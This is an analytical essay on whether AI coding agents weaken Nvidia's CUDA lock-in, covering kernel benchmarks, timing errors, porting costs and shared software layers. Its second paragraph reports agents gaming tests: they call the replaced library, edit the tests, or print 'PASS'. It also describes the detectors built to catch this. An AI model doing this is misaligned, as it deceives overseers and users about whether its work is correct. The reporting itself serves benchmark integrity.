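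A kernel can even pass a correctness test without calculating anything. If the test computes the correct answer and then releases the memory holding it, the new kernel may be given the same memory for its output. If the kernel writes nothing there, the correct answer remains. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) mentions this kind of leak as a possible flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark that much of this research builds on. It also cites a 2025 survey that found weak tests had overstated correctness by 31 per cent on KernelBench's first level.

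Agents also learn to exploit tests, for example by calling the library they were supposed to replace. *KernelGenBench* catches this by running each program twice, the second time with its kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the output stays the same, the original kernel wasn't producing it. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers had to stop their own agents from editing the tests, and also built a detector for programs that simply print "PASS".

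Faulty timing can make a slow kernel look fast. The host processor launches a kernel on the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the launch takes 10 microseconds and the kernel runs for 2 milliseconds, a timer that stops right after the launch makes the kernel look 200 times as fast as it is. GPUs also change their clock speed with temperature and power, so a kernel timed at 1.8 gigahertz can appear 50 per cent faster than an identical one timed at 1.2.

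Reported speedups also depend on the baseline. Many researchers compare generated kernels with PyTorch running one operation at a time, although torch.compile would make the model faster with no effort. Even against the easier baseline, 46.6 per cent of the correct kernels in *KernelBenchX* were slower, and another study found a TileLang kernel that passed its check but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch. Both figures appear in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), which also points out that if agents double the speed of kernels that take up 20 per cent of a model's running time, the whole model gets only 11 per cent faster.

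*FastKernels* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing agents' kernels with those in the leading model servers. In an example from Shan and colleagues, AMD's agent raised a model's overall speed on the MI355X by almost 22 per cent by rewriting one kind of matrix multiplication, but could improve some mixture-of-experts kernels by only about 10 per cent. These gains are smaller and more believable than the benchmarks' headline figures.

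### What remains after the code is written

The third premise, that lock-in is mostly the cost of writing code, is the weakest. The imaginary insurance firm would spend $1 million on switching and save $60,000 a month. Suppose that $400,000 of the $1 million pays for writing and tuning code, and the rest for testing and deploying the new system. If agents wrote and tuned the code for free, the firm would recover its costs in 10 months instead of 17. That might well change its decision, but most of the cost would remain.

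Agents can run tests as well, so the other $600,000 should also fall. The firm would still need somebody to decide which tests were enough, and that can be hard. Shan and colleagues describe a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, in AMD's own software, that used memory no earlier step had cleared. At some loads the model produced fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on school maths problems. AMD fixed that in June. A month later, the same model still scored about 80 per cent when serving exactly 64 simultaneous requests, compared with about 94 per cent at every other load tested. An insurer that tested only with one user, or with 100, would have found nothing wrong.

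Maintenance may take less work than sceptics expect. AMD's MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels, so Anthropic will have to redo much of its port for the chips it has agreed to deploy. If Claude can do this in another three days, the need to rewrite kernels for each generation will no longer be much of an objection.

But the rewriting would also require chips to test on. An engineer working on software for several linked servers used to need only a couple of servers. Now an engineer can run dozens of agents, and each agent needs its own GPUs. AMD was adding thousands of GPUs for its developers in 2026, but Shan and colleagues expected it to still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's capacity. AMD may therefore be held back less by its shortage of engineers than before, and more by its shortage of test hardware.

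Nvidia vice president Ankit Patel says the company uses coding agents to develop CUDA and test it more widely. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* suggests that agents might give Nvidia its next advantage. Agents could keep CUDA ahead in quality, but they wouldn't make leaving it expensive again, so customers could still switch to a cheaper rival that was good enough.

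Customers will also want somebody to call when the software fails. Anthropic can debug kernels that Claude wrote for it, but an insurer would probably rather use a server that thousands of other firms run. Such firms benefit most from coding agents when AMD or vLLM's developers use them.

### Why agents might need a common layer

Agents could also make a shared layer more valuable. They work best with good documentation, many examples, a trusted reference and automated tests, and a layer such as MAX can supply these once for all chips. Reyes and colleagues write that models pick up context quickly from Modular's code, documentation and knowledge base, and that its engineers also use agents to run benchmarks and analyse the results.

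Some of the failures in *KernelGenBench* support this view. On chips from the Chinese company Moore Threads, the compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and on Iluvatar's chips the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent uses tokens to rediscover each problem, whereas a shared layer could work around it once. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that coding agents and TileLang had together made AI software easier to develop.

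This is a good argument for shared tools, but the tools needn't be Modular's. AMD's ROCm.ai gives coding agents written "skills" that explain the conventions of AMD's software, and its optimisation tool raised a model's throughput by 38 per cent in an internal demonstration, according to NAND Research. Current models were also probably trained on much more CUDA and Triton code than Mojo, a newer language. Modular's decision to publish its compiler and kernels should help close this gap over time.

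A shared layer could also become less valuable even if it still saves the same proportion of the work. For a company with 100 models and four kinds of chip, a shared layer might cut 400 porting jobs to 240. At $50,000 a job, that saves $8 million. If agents cut the price of a job to $2,000, it saves only $320,000, and the company may decide that the saving isn't worth depending on Qualcomm. The saving would be closer to $8 million if people still have to check every port, and closer to $320,000 if agents can do most of the checking.

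### Comparing ports with and without the layer

The closest existing comparison is between Modular's and Claude's work on the same AMD chip. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Modular's engineers got MAX running well on it in two weeks. They already had kernels for AMD's previous GPUs and were preparing MAX for a public demonstration. A year later, Claude took three days, but Anthropic's figure covers only the reading of prompts. On Qualcomm's older card, a much less familiar chip, the work still took months with the shared layer and agents together.

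A proper experiment would have two teams port the same model to a chip with little public code, using the same agents, budget and test hardware. One team would start from MAX and the other from the chipmaker's own compiler. The testers would count engineers' hours, tokens and chip time until each port passed tests that the agents hadn't seen and reached an agreed speed. Both teams would then port a second model, and later move to the chip's successor, because a shared layer should save more each time. If the team without MAX kept up on the later jobs, the case for a portable layer would be weak.

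Qualcomm could run this experiment, since it has the AI200, its own older software and Modular's. Until somebody does, the behaviour of small chipmakers is a rough guide. D-Matrix's chief executive endorsed Modular two weeks after Nixon's claim appeared, so he evidently didn't think software written in 10 hours had solved his company's problem.
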